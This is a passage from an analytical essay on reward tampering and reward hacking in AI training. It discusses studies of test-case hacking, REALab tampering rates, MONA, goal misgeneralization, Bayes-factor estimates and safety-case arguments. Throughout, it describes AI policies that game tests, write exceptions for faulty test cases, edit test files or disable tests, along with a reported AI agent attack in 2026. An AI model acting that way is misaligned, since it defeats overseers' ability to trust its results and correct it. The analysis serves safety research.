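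The retraining result concerns only the last stage of training. By then the models had already learned to tamper, and the later training did not completely remove the behaviour. One possible reason is that the retraining rarely reached the situations in which the models tampered. Another is that they tampered so rarely that training had few examples to correct.

A rate below 1% is easy to miss. Suppose a model tampers in 0.5% of episodes. The chance of seeing no tampering at all in 100 independent test episodes is

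0.995^100 ≈ 61%

With 1,000 episodes it falls to about 0.7%. Finding no tampering in a small test is therefore weak evidence against tampering at the rates in this experiment. Those rates could still matter for a system that handles thousands of tasks a day.

Uuk and colleagues rate the study's validity as "proceed with caution" in all three respects they examine: whether it measures what it claims to, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They are particularly concerned that the training series may not resemble anything that arises naturally. That seems fair for the exact series, but a model that earns reward for gaming some of its tasks is less artificial. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b had such a history, and the reward for hacking was again missing only from the tests.

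MONA does not rule this out, because it still rewards single-step hacks, such as a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. A model that learned to write such programs might later extend the habit to tampering that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with other methods that deal with single-step hacks. A further reason to do so is that continuing to reward these hacks could undermine the part of the behaviour that the theorem covers.

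To measure how far habits spread, we need a model whose training gave it no opportunity to hack its reward. *Steering RL Training*, a project that compares ways of preventing reward hacking, trains most of its models in an environment with a loophole but trains a baseline model in a version without it. A method succeeds if its model hacks no more often than the baseline and performs at least as well. This is a better standard than zero hacking, because a model may hack at some rate even when the last stage of training never rewarded it. But the loophole is missing only from that stage, so the baseline can't show how a model would behave if it had never had an incentive to hack during training.

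### Clean outputs that carry a tendency

The policies discussed so far had earned reward for gaming at some point. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to hack from training that reinforced only honest answers.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and simple programming problems that each came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a task might ask for the smallest of three numbers, while the wrong test case listed 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct program would fail this test. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack.

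The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write exceptions for the wrong ones, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. Under this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, and removed any hacks that remained. This left 146 answers, each consisting of some reasoning and a program.
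3. They replaced the instruction with a more innocent one and trained the model on the honest answers. They call this re-contextualization. For comparison, they also trained a copy on the same kind of answers with the original instruction left in place.
4. They tested both models on new problems of the same type, with and without the instruction to hack.

The re-contextualized model hacked significantly more often than the baseline. The comparison model hacked less often than before, as one would expect after training on its own honest answers.

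The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the programs. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model identified the error and considered a workaround, then wrote the correct program. The original instruction explains why a model would reason this way. When the instruction is removed, training teaches the model to mention the tests unprompted.

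Training on data in which every program is honest can still increase hacking, because it can make the model consider hacking more often, even as it makes the model less likely to go through with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model considers hacking on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, for a hack rate of 5%. If training raises the first figure to 40% and lowers the second to a quarter of the time, the hack rate doubles to 10%. The same training can reduce hacking in a model that already considers it on 90% of problems, because that figure can't rise much. If this model also goes through with it half the time before training and a quarter of the time after, its hack rate falls from 45% to about 22%.

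A commenter on the study suggested that the results with other models fit this pattern. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot before training. In every model, re-contextualized training still led to more hacking than training with the original instruction.

These comparisons also help rule out another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to a copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Researchers expect subliminal learning to depend on the two models having the same origin. Since the data also affected other models, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal, though subliminal learning may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest.

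Hacks that slipped through the filtering seem unlikely to explain the result. A language model did the first round of filtering, and the researchers found two or three hacks that it had missed. But there were only 146 answers, so they could check many by hand, and they removed the hacks they found. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge has to decide which one is the hack.

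Another objection is that the filter may mostly remove problems that invite hacking. The remaining answers might then come from problems where a hack was never practical, and the model may have come no closer to hacking than talking about it. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this concern, because even a problem that often leads to hacks will usually yield an honest answer. Commenters also disputed whether training and testing matched. The problems came from the same source, but the researchers removed hacks from the training answers and could not remove them from the behaviour they were testing.

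The most useful missing experiment would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If the increase disappeared, the reasoning would be the cause. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable. They guessed that halving the share of reasoning that mentions tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

In the study, re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, the ordinary training kept the instruction to hack, so that model may have learned to hack mainly when told to. Training on hacks with the instruction removed produced the most hacking.

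Nothing in the fine-tuning rewarded hacking, and the selection of answers worked against it. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini, and that training may have rewarded something similar, so the result can't show what happens to a model that has never been rewarded for anything like hacking. Fine-tuning still made one of the two copies of GPT-4o-mini more likely to hack. Earlier training may have determined how readily the model went from considering a hack to writing one, but it can't explain the difference between the copies, because they had the same history until fine-tuning and differed only in the instruction attached to their training answers.

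By the definitions used here, writing an exception for a faulty test is gaming rather than tampering, because the model doesn't change the tests. The mechanism would also apply to reasoning about how to edit the test file. It could also occur under decoupled approval or MONA if the model writes out its reasoning and training reinforces it along with the approved action. Neither proof covers the content of the reasoning.

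It is unclear how common this is in practice. Azarbal and colleagues say re-contextualization is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack their rewards. They deliberately prompted the model to reason about hacking and then hid the prompt. A developer who didn't do this would get the same combination only if something else caused it, such as a training method that makes a model reason more about how its work will be scored.

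Alex Turner, who mentored the project, takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Another commenter thought it supports only the narrower claim that a model trained on text containing reasoning will produce more of that reasoning. It is less clear whether training also strengthens a motive that never appears in the text, because training favours whatever change most easily makes the rewarded text more likely, and that change may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text. The narrower reading seems right for this experiment. It is also more encouraging, since a developer can search written reasoning for signs of trouble before training on it.

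In later work, Azarbal reversed the method to reduce misbehaviour. The model answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained to give those answers under a more permissive instruction. If training on clean answers can pass on a bad tendency, it should also be able to pass on a good one.

### Learned goals that tampering would serve

A policy can also tamper because it has learned a goal for which tampering is useful. Suppose a designer trains an agent in a version of Camera Dropbox where the camera hangs out of reach. The camera always sees the first box go in and ends the episode, so no agent can deliver more than one. A policy that aims to deliver one box and a policy that aims to deliver as many as possible will behave identically and earn the same reward. In a room where a box can block the camera, the second policy could deliver more boxes by blocking it.

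Tampering was impossible throughout this agent's training, so no stage could have rewarded it. If a trained policy behaved like this, its behaviour would be the clearest possible case of tampering after training that never gave an incentive to tamper, and it would also be a case of goal misgeneralization.

There is little direct evidence that goal misgeneralization leads to reward tampering. Uuk and colleagues include only one study of it, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), in which training language models on a narrow task made them misbehave much more broadly. Uuk and colleagues doubt that this is goal misgeneralization, because the behaviour may be random or inconsistent rather than the pursuit of a goal. They also object that the definition of goal misgeneralization lumps together several kinds of failure. The study is therefore a weak basis for predicting that a model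 will tamper to pursue a learned goal.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this route in their paper on MONA. They say that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid them. If developers succeed in giving a model a "character", that character may pursue hacks that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage. They also note that myopic training can produce policies that work over long periods, just as models trained to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs.

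The loan experiment gives this caveat some support. The model seems to have been reluctant to mention nationality before reinforcement learning, and it remained reluctant even though training rewarded mentioning it. A harmful disposition might survive in the same way, especially if nothing in training could penalise it.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo for this concern. In 2020, Ngo argued against relying on myopic training, partly because it doesn't necessarily produce a policy that plans only one step ahead. To score well under myopic training, the policy has to choose actions that the overseer considers useful in the long run. One way to do that is to work out the long-run consequences, as an ordinary agent does.

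A short calculation makes the point precise. Let M(s,a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let γ be the discount applied to each step of delay. For any approval function M, we can define a reward

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent that maximises the total discounted R has the same best actions as a myopic agent that maximises M.

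Suppose an agent has to fetch a box and then deliver it, and γ is 0.9. In the first state, the overseer gives 0.9 for fetching the box and 0.81 for waiting. Once the agent has the box, the overseer gives 1 for delivering it, which ends the task, and 0.9 for waiting. The formula turns these scores into ordinary rewards:

| Action | Approval | Best approval at the next step | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
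| Wait without the box | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 |
| Fetch the box | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| Wait with the box | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| Deliver the box | 1 | 0 (task over) | 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

The myopic agent with these approval scores should therefore act like a far-sighted agent that earns a single point for delivery. A policy that plans towards delivery does equally well in both types of training, so myopic training gives us no particular reason to expect a policy without long-term plans. In a new environment, the planning policy might tamper as part of its plan for delivery.

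The equivalence assumes, as Ngo recognised, that the agent cannot interfere with the training process. If the agent can act to raise its feedback at later steps, ordinary training reinforces the earlier steps that make this possible, but myopic training does not. The calculation therefore doesn't contradict MONA's theorem. It shows that training can remove the reward for long-term schemes without removing the ability or inclination to plan them.

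Supporters of myopic training can accept that it may not produce short-sighted thinking. They defend it on the grounds that people make less dangerous mistakes when they approve individual actions than when they reward outcomes. A small error in a reward for outcomes can make it worthwhile to seize resources or disable oversight, whereas a person judging individual actions would have to approve each of those steps. This is a good reason to prefer approval, but it is about what training rewards, and approval offers much less protection against a goal the policy has learned by generalizing from that training.

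Ngo also doubted that positive feedback for tampering during training would be an important cause of tampering. If developers take even basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to find and modify its training code by random exploration. An agent that did modify the code would probably know what it was doing and already want to do it. On this view, developers should worry about how such intentions arise, and removing the reward for tampering does little to prevent them.

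If Ngo is right, we can infer less than it seems from whether a policy was trained with a tampering incentive, because the incentive would rarely have shaped the policy. The argument is convincing for tampering that requires breaking into a well-protected training system. It is much less convincing when a model can edit the test file in a coding task or flatter a human rater, because a model can stumble on those methods during training. Ngo also found the case for incentives stronger when the tampering consists of manipulating people.

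Even there, he thought that myopic training would help less than its supporters expected. A system might, for example, write a novel one paragraph at a time, with an overseer who approves each paragraph. To judge whether the first paragraph is a good start, the overseer has to predict where the story is going. If the predicted novel contains effective propaganda, the prediction may sway the overseer, who then approves the paragraph that leads there. In that case the incentive was present all along, because the planned later paragraphs affected the approval of the first. An overseer who predicts too vaguely for this to happen might also predict too vaguely to teach the system to write a good novel.

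### The state of the evidence

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for both reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Three of the researchers independently scored each study's validity and settled differences by majority vote. Under their rules, one study of modest validity is enough for this rating if no other study contradicts it. The rating for goal misgeneralization is based on only one study, while the rating for reward hacking is based on two, Denison and colleagues' experiment and another on specification gaming in reasoning models.

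The researchers also checked how much the ratings depend on how strict the scoring is. Both properties fall to "speculative" under stricter scoring and remain "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that weak evidence about those systems doesn't rule out any behaviour in more capable ones. They add that researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties.

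The review doesn't sort studies by whether earlier training had rewarded the behaviour, so we can't use its ratings to learn how policies behave when their training never rewarded it. A more direct test would train two groups of policies from the same starting point, with one group trained so that tampering would increase reward at some stage and the other so that it never would. The researchers would then put both groups in new environments where tampering was possible, and compare them with a policy that can do the task but disturbs other things at random.

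This is feasible for small networks that start from random values. The secure-reward agent in REALab already has the required training history, but Uesato and colleagues tested it on the task it had trained for. Its 6% rate therefore includes accidents and is not evidence of how its habits or goals would carry over to a new environment.

The test is much harder to set up for a language model. A developer can remove the reward for tampering from every round of reinforcement learning, but the model will already have learned to predict human-written text, some of which describes cheating on tests and exploiting bugs. Predicting such text earns no reward for tampering, so the model's training could formally contain no tampering incentive and still include many examples of how to tamper. Azarbal and colleagues' experiment suggests that later training can make a model more likely to use such knowledge,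 even when that training reinforces only honest answers.

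## Calculating how much each finding should change our estimate

Nobody has run the comparison of matched policies described above, but we can use existing tampering rates to estimate roughly how much it matters whether a design has a tampering incentive. The best rates come from REALab's Unlock Door task, where Uesato and colleagues measured agents with and without an incentive in the same room. They didn't calculate Bayes factors, so the factors below are our own illustrative calculations from their rates.

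### From tampering rates to Bayes factors

The calculation uses odds. If an event has probability x, its odds are

O(x) = x / (1 − x)

so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. A Bayes factor is the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of a claim. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write the rule as "posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds", where the prior odds are those before we learn the finding and the posterior odds are those after.

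The claim here is that a policy will tamper in one particular episode. Let a be the tampering rate of policies whose training gave them an incentive, b the rate of policies whose training did not, and p the share of designs that have an incentive. Before we know which kind of design we are looking at, the probability of tampering is

m = pa + (1 − p)b

If we learn that the design has an incentive, the probability becomes a. If we learn that it has none, the probability becomes b. Therefore:

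- "Present" multiplies the odds of tampering by O(a)/O(m).
- "Absent" divides the odds of tampering by O(m)/O(b).

For now, assume that both findings are always correct and that we know nothing else about the design. In Unlock Door, the standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and the decoupled policy-gradient agent in 6%. If half of all designs have an incentive, 1,000 episodes divide up like this:

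| | Tampering | No tampering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design with an incentive | 390 | 110 | 500 |
| Design without an incentive | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| All designs | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Designs with an incentive account for 93% of the episodes with tampering (390 of 420) and 19% of those without (110 of 580). The ratio of these shares, about 4.9, is the factor for "present". Designs without an incentive account for 81% of the episodes without tampering and 7% of those with it, which gives a factor of about 11.3 for "absent".

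By this measure the absence of an incentive is the stronger finding. But both findings change the probability by 36 percentage points, from 42% to 78% if an incentive is present and to 6% if it is absent. The factors differ because falling to 6% divides the probability by seven, while rising to 78% doesn't quite double it. Percentage points are better for estimating how many more or fewer incidents to expect, and factors are better for combining the finding with other evidence.

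### How common incentives are

The result changes a great deal with p:

| Share of designs with an incentive (p) | Probability of tampering before the finding (m) | "Present" multiplies the odds by | "Absent" divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 23 | 2.4 |
| 0.36 | 32% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 4.9 | 11.3 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 1.5 | 38 |

If nine in ten designs have a tampering incentive, we already expect this one to have it, so a proof that it does barely changes our estimate, while a proof that it doesn't changes it a lot. If only one in ten designs has the incentive, the reverse is true.

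The two factors always multiply to the same number, because O(m) cancels:

O(a)/O(m) × O(m)/O(b) = O(a)/O(b) ≈ 56

Any change in p that makes one finding more informative therefore makes the other less informative. An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains that this is because a prior probability is a weighted average of the two possible posterior probabilities, so it must lie between them. If the prior is already close to a, our estimate can't move much further in that direction.

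If an incentive is present with probability p, and the behaviour has probability a = 78% with an incentive and b = 6% without one, then finding an incentive raises our estimate by (1 − p)(a − b) and finding none lowers it by p(a − b). The rarer finding therefore always produces the larger change in percentage points. At p = 0.9, the changes are about 7 points up and 65 points down. The rarer finding also changes the odds by the larger factor, except when p is between about 0.36 and 0.5. In that range, incentives are the rarer case, but finding none still changes the odds more because 6% is closer to zero than 78% is to 100%.

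Which finding is stronger depends on the designs someone has in mind, so two careful people can disagree about it. Someone who mostly sees models trained on the outcomes of editable coding tasks should use a high p, while someone who reviews only designs that specialists built to prevent tampering should use a low one.

The Bayes factor in the table changes with p because p affects the share of tampering episodes that come from designs with an incentive, as well as the prior odds. A figure such as 11.3 is therefore not a fixed property of incentive-free designs. This is consistent with Kass and Raftery's statement that a Bayes factor is the same regardless of the prior odds, since they take the probability of the data under each hypothesis as given.

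### A closer comparison

The gap between 78% and 6% reflects the switch to myopic training on approval as well as decoupling. The ordinary approval agent trained with policy gradients, which tampered in 18% of episodes, is a closer match for the decoupled one. With a = 0.18 and b = 0.06, the factors are much smaller:

| p | "Present" multiplies the odds by | "Absent" divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
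| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The two factors are now equal near p = 0.38, and their product is only 3.4. Neither finding can change the odds by more than a factor of 3.4, whatever p is. This limit applies to a reviewer who already knows that training was myopic and used approval, and wants to know what a proof about decoupling adds. The earlier product of 56 applies to a reviewer who has to choose between ordinary reinforcement learning and the whole decoupled approval package.

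In Seek-Avoid, where the supervisor penalised tampering, the ordinary and decoupled policy-gradient agents each tampered in 1% of episodes. If a and b are equal, both factors are 1, and learning whether the feedback was decoupled should not change our estimate.

Small errors in b matter more than larger errors in a, at least for the finding of absence. With the original pair at p = 0.5, changing a by ten points, to 0.68 or 0.88, puts the factor for "absent" between 9 and 14. Changing b by only three points, to 0.03 or 0.09, puts it between 22 and 8, while the factor for "present" stays close to 5. The decoupled agent's rate could differ by up to 3% between training runs, so the 11.3 is best read as roughly ten.

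### Adding misgeneralization

The 6% rate comes from an agent in its training environment. In new situations, habits and goals it learned could lead it to tamper even without an incentive. Suppose this raises b to 0.30 and leaves a at 0.78. At p = 0.5, the factor for "present" falls from 4.9 to 3.0, and the factor for "absent" falls from 11.3 to 2.7. Finding no incentive would then change our estimate slightly less than finding one, instead of much more.

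Policies trained with an incentive can misgeneralize too, so it is a little unfair to add misgeneralization to only one side. Suppose instead that, in both kinds of design, misgeneralization causes tampering in about a quarter of the episodes that would otherwise have had none. Then b is still 0.30, but a rises to about 0.84, and the factors are 3.9 for "present" and 3.1 for "absent". The conclusion is much the same. The value of 0.30 is invented, and no good measurement exists to replace it for a policy that never had an incentive at any stage of training.

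### When the diagram may be wrong

So far a report that no incentive exists has always been true. In practice someone may have left an arrow out of the diagram. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied the general problem in connection with catastrophic risks such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders. An expert who calculates a very low probability for an event has really calculated its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

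P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the diagram is wrong and that the design has an incentive after all. The probability of tampering after a report of absence is then

0.06 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.132

or about 13%, more than twice the original 6%. More than half of that 13% comes from the cases where the diagram is wrong. At p = 0.5, the factor for "absent" falls from 11.3 to 4.8. The probability before the finding stays at 42%, because a mistake in the analysis doesn't change how the designs themselves behave.

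A 10% chance of error weakens a finding of presence less than a finding of absence. It lowers the probability of tampering after a finding of presence from 78% to 71%, and the factor from 4.9 to 3.3. The effect is smaller because 78% is less extreme than the 6% estimate after a finding of absence, and Ord and colleagues show that possible flaws in an argument matter most when its conclusion is close to 0% or 100%. Errors about presence should also be rarer, since one worked example of profitable tampering is enough to show that the incentive exists.

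This limit applies even to a design that would never lead to tampering if its diagram were right. With b = 0 and no possibility of error, a report of absence would rule tampering out, and its factor would be infinite. With a 10% chance of error, the probability of tampering is 7.8% and the factor is about 7.6. Ord and colleagues similarly point out that a report calling a catastrophe impossible shows only that it is impossible if the report's argument holds.

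Is 10% a reasonable figure? Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three, and multiply the probabilities that each part is in order. Applied to a causal diagram, the theory is the path criterion, the model is the set of arrows drawn for this system, and the calculation is the tracing of paths through them. With invented values of 99.9%, 92% and 98%, the product is

0.999 × 0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

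Most of the doubt is about the model. Many people can check the proof of the path criterion, which takes a few lines, but few know the details that determine whether the arrows match a large training system. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues cite error rates from other fields, including dose errors of about 1% to 2% in hospitals and a sample of papers from two leading journals in which 11% of the statistical results were flawed. These rates don't transfer directly to causal diagrams, but they make it hard to defend putting the chance that an analysis is wrong at one in a million.

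A mistake may restore only part of the incentive. For example, leaving the importance-sampling correction out of decoupled Q-learning raised the tampering rate only from 12% to 19%. A 10% chance of that mistake would raise the expected rate from 12% to 12.7%. The 78% used above is therefore too high for some errors, and a reviewer should ask what kind of arrow is most likely to be missing.

A second argument can recover most of what was lost if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 10% chance of being flawed, are both flawed only 1% of the time, which brings the probability of tampering to 6.7% and the factor back to about 10. But a second team that traces the same paths through the same diagram adds very little, because both teams would miss the same arrow. An experiment that gives agents a real chance to tamper is much closer to independent.

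### Failing to find an incentive

A developer may report that its staff looked for ways to earn reward by tampering and found none. This is weaker evidence than a proof that none exist, and how much weaker depends on how likely the search was to find any that existed. The essay on Read the Sequences gives the general principle that a missing observation may be strong or very weak evidence of absence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce the observation.

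Suppose a search finds an incentive 60% of the time when there is one, and never reports one that doesn't exist. With p = 0.5, 29% of the designs that pass the search still have an incentive. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of tampering is 27% and the factor is 2.0, compared with 11.3 for a correct proof. If the search finds 95% of incentives, the factor is 7.0. The figure of 2.0 may be too low, since an incentive that the developer's staff can't find may also be one the agent rarely discovers.

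Kass and Raftery describe a similar problem in statistics. Kass collected the basketball player Larry Bird's shooting record over 44 games to see whether he had good and bad days. The data did not reject the hypothesis that his chance of scoring was the same in every game, but this could have been because the hypothesis was true or because 44 games were too few. To tell which, we have to say what the data would probably look like if the hypothesis were false. In a search for incentives, this means planting some and counting how many the searchers find.

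Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when we would strongly expect to find evidence. Researchers who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence without such an expectation. Brewer thinks they are justified because the argument leads them to investigate related hypotheses. Our calculation doesn't require a strong expectation either, since even the 60% search halves the odds. But Brewer's point suggests that a failed search is also a good reason to investigate where an incentive could have been missed.

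### From one episode to a whole policy

All of these factors concern tampering in one episode. People who judge a system often want to know something else, such as whether the policy ever tampers. If it tampers in 6% of episodes, independently, the chance of at least one case in 50 episodes is

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

A finding of absence, which looked strong for one episode, changes the estimate little when the claim covers 50 episodes. Take the closer pair of rates, 18% and 6%, with p = 0.5. Before any finding, the chance of at least one case in 50 episodes is about 97.7%. "Absent" lowers it to 95.5% and divides the odds by 2.0. "Present" raises it to 99.995% and multiplies the odds by about 470. For a single episode, "absent" changed the odds more than "present" did. The factor of 470 has little practical use, though, since anyone already 97.7% sure would probably make the same decision at 99.995%.

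For a policy to have a 95% chance of no tampering in 50 independent episodes, its tampering rate has to be about 0.1% per episode. For 10,000 episodes, the rate has to be about one in 200,000. No result from REALab comes near that, and even the agent with secure reward had a rate of 6%. Because the measure also counts clumsiness, it is a poor test of the claim that a policy never tampers.

Episodes may not be independent, which can greatly change the chance of seeing tampering. An average rate of 6% could mean that every policy tampers in 6% of its episodes, which gives a 95% chance of seeing tampering in 50 episodes of one policy. It could also mean that 6% of policies always tamper and the rest never do, which gives a 6% chance. The REALab results favour the first reading for that task. The decoupled agent's rate was an average over two trained policies that differed by less than 3%, so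 it did not come from one that always tampered and one that never did. Other systems could differ, especially if tampering depends on a goal that only some training runs produce.

An error in the diagram also affects every episode. Treating the 13.2% from the earlier calculation as an independent risk in each episode gives a 0.08% chance of no tampering in 50 episodes. The correct calculation allows a 90% chance that the policy's tampering rate is 6% and a 10% chance that it is 78%, which gives about 4%, roughly 50 times as high.

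### Using the factors without knowing p

The rates a and b come from one simulated room, where the researchers deliberately put the feedback mechanism within the agent's reach. A language model that can edit a test file has different opportunities to tamper and a different training history, so we can't infer its rates from REALab.

The share p is harder still to estimate. There seems to be no published count of how many training setups for the most capable models reward tampering, and the answer would depend on what counts as one setup. A developer could estimate p for its own work by checking a random sample of its training environments for any form of tampering that would raise the reward, but an outside reviewer usually can't.

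A reviewer can calculate O(a)/O(b) without knowing p. This ratio is the largest factor by which either finding could change the odds. If comparable systems tampered at 18% with the incentive and 6% without it, neither finding can change the odds of tampering in an episode by more than a factor of 3.4, so p isn't worth a long dispute. If the rates were 78% and 6%, the limit would be 56, and p would be worth estimating, even roughly.

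## What an incentive-free design can support in a safety argument

In industries where accidents can kill people, companies often have to justify in writing that a system is safe enough to use, in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both training and deploying the most capable AI models, where "safe enough" means that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

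The main claim of a safety case is about risk, and smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence. An incentive-free design can support the claim that training does not reinforce a particular kind of tampering. The claim that the trained policy will not tamper needs further premises. A claim about risk must also account for how much damage tampering would do. A model that occasionally edits the tests for its code may be acceptably safe for a hobby project but not for medical software.

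### A weak argument and a repaired one

Suppose a developer trains a coding model and rewards it for passing tests. At first, the model can raise its reward by editing the test files. The developer then has the scoring program use its own copy of the tests, which the model cannot reach, and trains the model further. The developer argues:

1. In the new setup, editing the test files brings no extra reward.
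2. Therefore, the model will not tamper with the process that scores it.

The first statement may well be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. The model may have learned to edit test files under the old setup, and it may be able to influence its score in ways that don't involve test files.

A repaired argument starts from the same first statement but concludes only that this model tampers in fewer than one in a thousand coding tasks like those the developer tested. It also needs six premises that the weak argument leaves out.

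| Added premise | Example of what would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the analysis includes every kind of tampering that the conclusion mentions | People also rate the code, and the model can mislead them |
| Implementation: the training program matched the causal diagram throughout the run | The scoring program still reads a settings file that the model can edit |
| History: no earlier stage rewarded tampering or similar gaming, or later training removed the habit | The model still edits test files when it meets an unfamiliar kind of task |
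| Other sources: the model has not acquired a tendency to tamper from its training text or by generalizing a goal | The model has learned to get tasks finished at any cost, and disables a test that stands in the way |
| Accidents: doing the task competently rarely disturbs the scoring | The model's usual clean-up command also deletes test files |
| Conditions of use: the model in use is the one the developer tested, and its tasks resemble the tests | The developer trains the model further or gives it much longer tasks |

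The coverage and implementation premises are enough to support the claim about what training reinforces. The other four connect that claim to the policy's behaviour, and a proof about incentives provides no evidence for any of them.

The implementation premise can fail even when a developer has a clear policy. According to the secondhand summary *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some reinforcement learning runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) to calculate reward, which was against OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reportedly fixed the fault and found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor. The fault did not necessarily reward tampering, but it shows that a training program can contain a reward pathway that the developer had decided to exclude.

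The repaired argument may look less convincing than the weak one because it has more places to fail. If each of the six premises had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

But the weak argument depends on the same premises without stating them, so it is no safer. Even if one premise fails, tampering may still be rare. The clean-up command might delete a test file once in a million tasks, and the conclusion would still be true. Listing the premises lets a reviewer see which has the least evidence.

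### Whether the claim survives gains in capability

Everitt and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues value incentive-free designs because they don't depend on detecting tampering and they keep working as agents become more capable. Both are advantages over the usual remedy, which Farquhar and colleagues call "patching". In patching, a developer notices bad behaviour and changes the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. This works only for behaviour that the developer can recognise as bad.

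Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the problem with AlphaGo, a program that played Go against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Their confusion did no harm because the rules of Go specify perfectly what counts as winning. When a reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy might be a discovery or a way of exploiting the reward. The people in charge may be unable to tell which, and they could not patch a hack they mistook for brilliant play. If tampering earns nothing, training won't reinforce it, whether or not anyone notices it.

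This is valuable in a safety case because a developer has to repeat the behavioural tests for each more capable model but can keep using the proof as long as the diagram stays correct.

Everitt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they restrict their analysis to outer alignment, and so to what training rewards. They take the term from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who consider a learned model that pursues objectives of its own. If tampering would serve such an objective, greater capability makes the problem worse, because the model becomes better at finding opportunities to tamper and at concealing what it does.

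Farquhar and colleagues write, using these quotation marks themselves, that a MONA agent may "know" how to carry out an undetectable hack but will not "choose" to, because it does not "care" about later returns. This is true of an agent that maximises the reward used in MONA training. But a trained policy may have learned to pursue something else, as they acknowledge when they warn that a model's "character" could lead it to hack.

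The proofs also assume online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns while it acts in the environment where its reward is calculated. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to training that collects data first and learns from it later, but they leave the details to further work. A developer who trains on stored data needs to work out those details.

Supporters of incentive-free designs are right about what training reinforces, which is enough reason to remove a tampering incentive where doing so is easy. But the phrase "robust to arbitrary increases in capability" applies only to the claim about what training reinforces. A developer who applies it to the trained policy needs new evidence for the premises about history, other sources, accidents and conditions of use each time the model becomes more capable.

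### The cost in performance

Some incentive-free designs have almost no drawbacks. Scoring a program with a separate copy of the tests, for example, still lets the model learn any honest way to write it.

MONA may reduce performance much more, because it gives the agent no reason to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes excellent strategies along with harmful ones. No human overseer could have predicted how good AlphaGo's 37th move was, so human approval would not have encouraged it. They describe a trade-off between an agent's ability to discover new strategies and the strength of the evidence that its actions will do good.

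Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA because they considered the risks from those systems limited. They proposed studying it in preparation for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. A developer who follows this advice can't use MONA's theorem in a safety case for a present model. The developer should instead acknowledge that training may have rewarded multi-step tampering, and rely more on tests, monitoring and restrictions on what the model can access.

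The reason for that advice has weakened since then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems, so it is harder to describe the risks from the most capable models as limited. But the attack doesn't establish that developers should now adopt MONA. It seems nobody has published a measurement of how much MONA reduces the performance of models of this kind, and nobody has shown that it would have prevented the attack. The case for using it seems strongest where an overseer can judge each step well and tampering would do serious damage. It seems weakest in open-ended research, where the aim is often to find an approach that no overseer would have predicted.

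### Held-out chances to tamper

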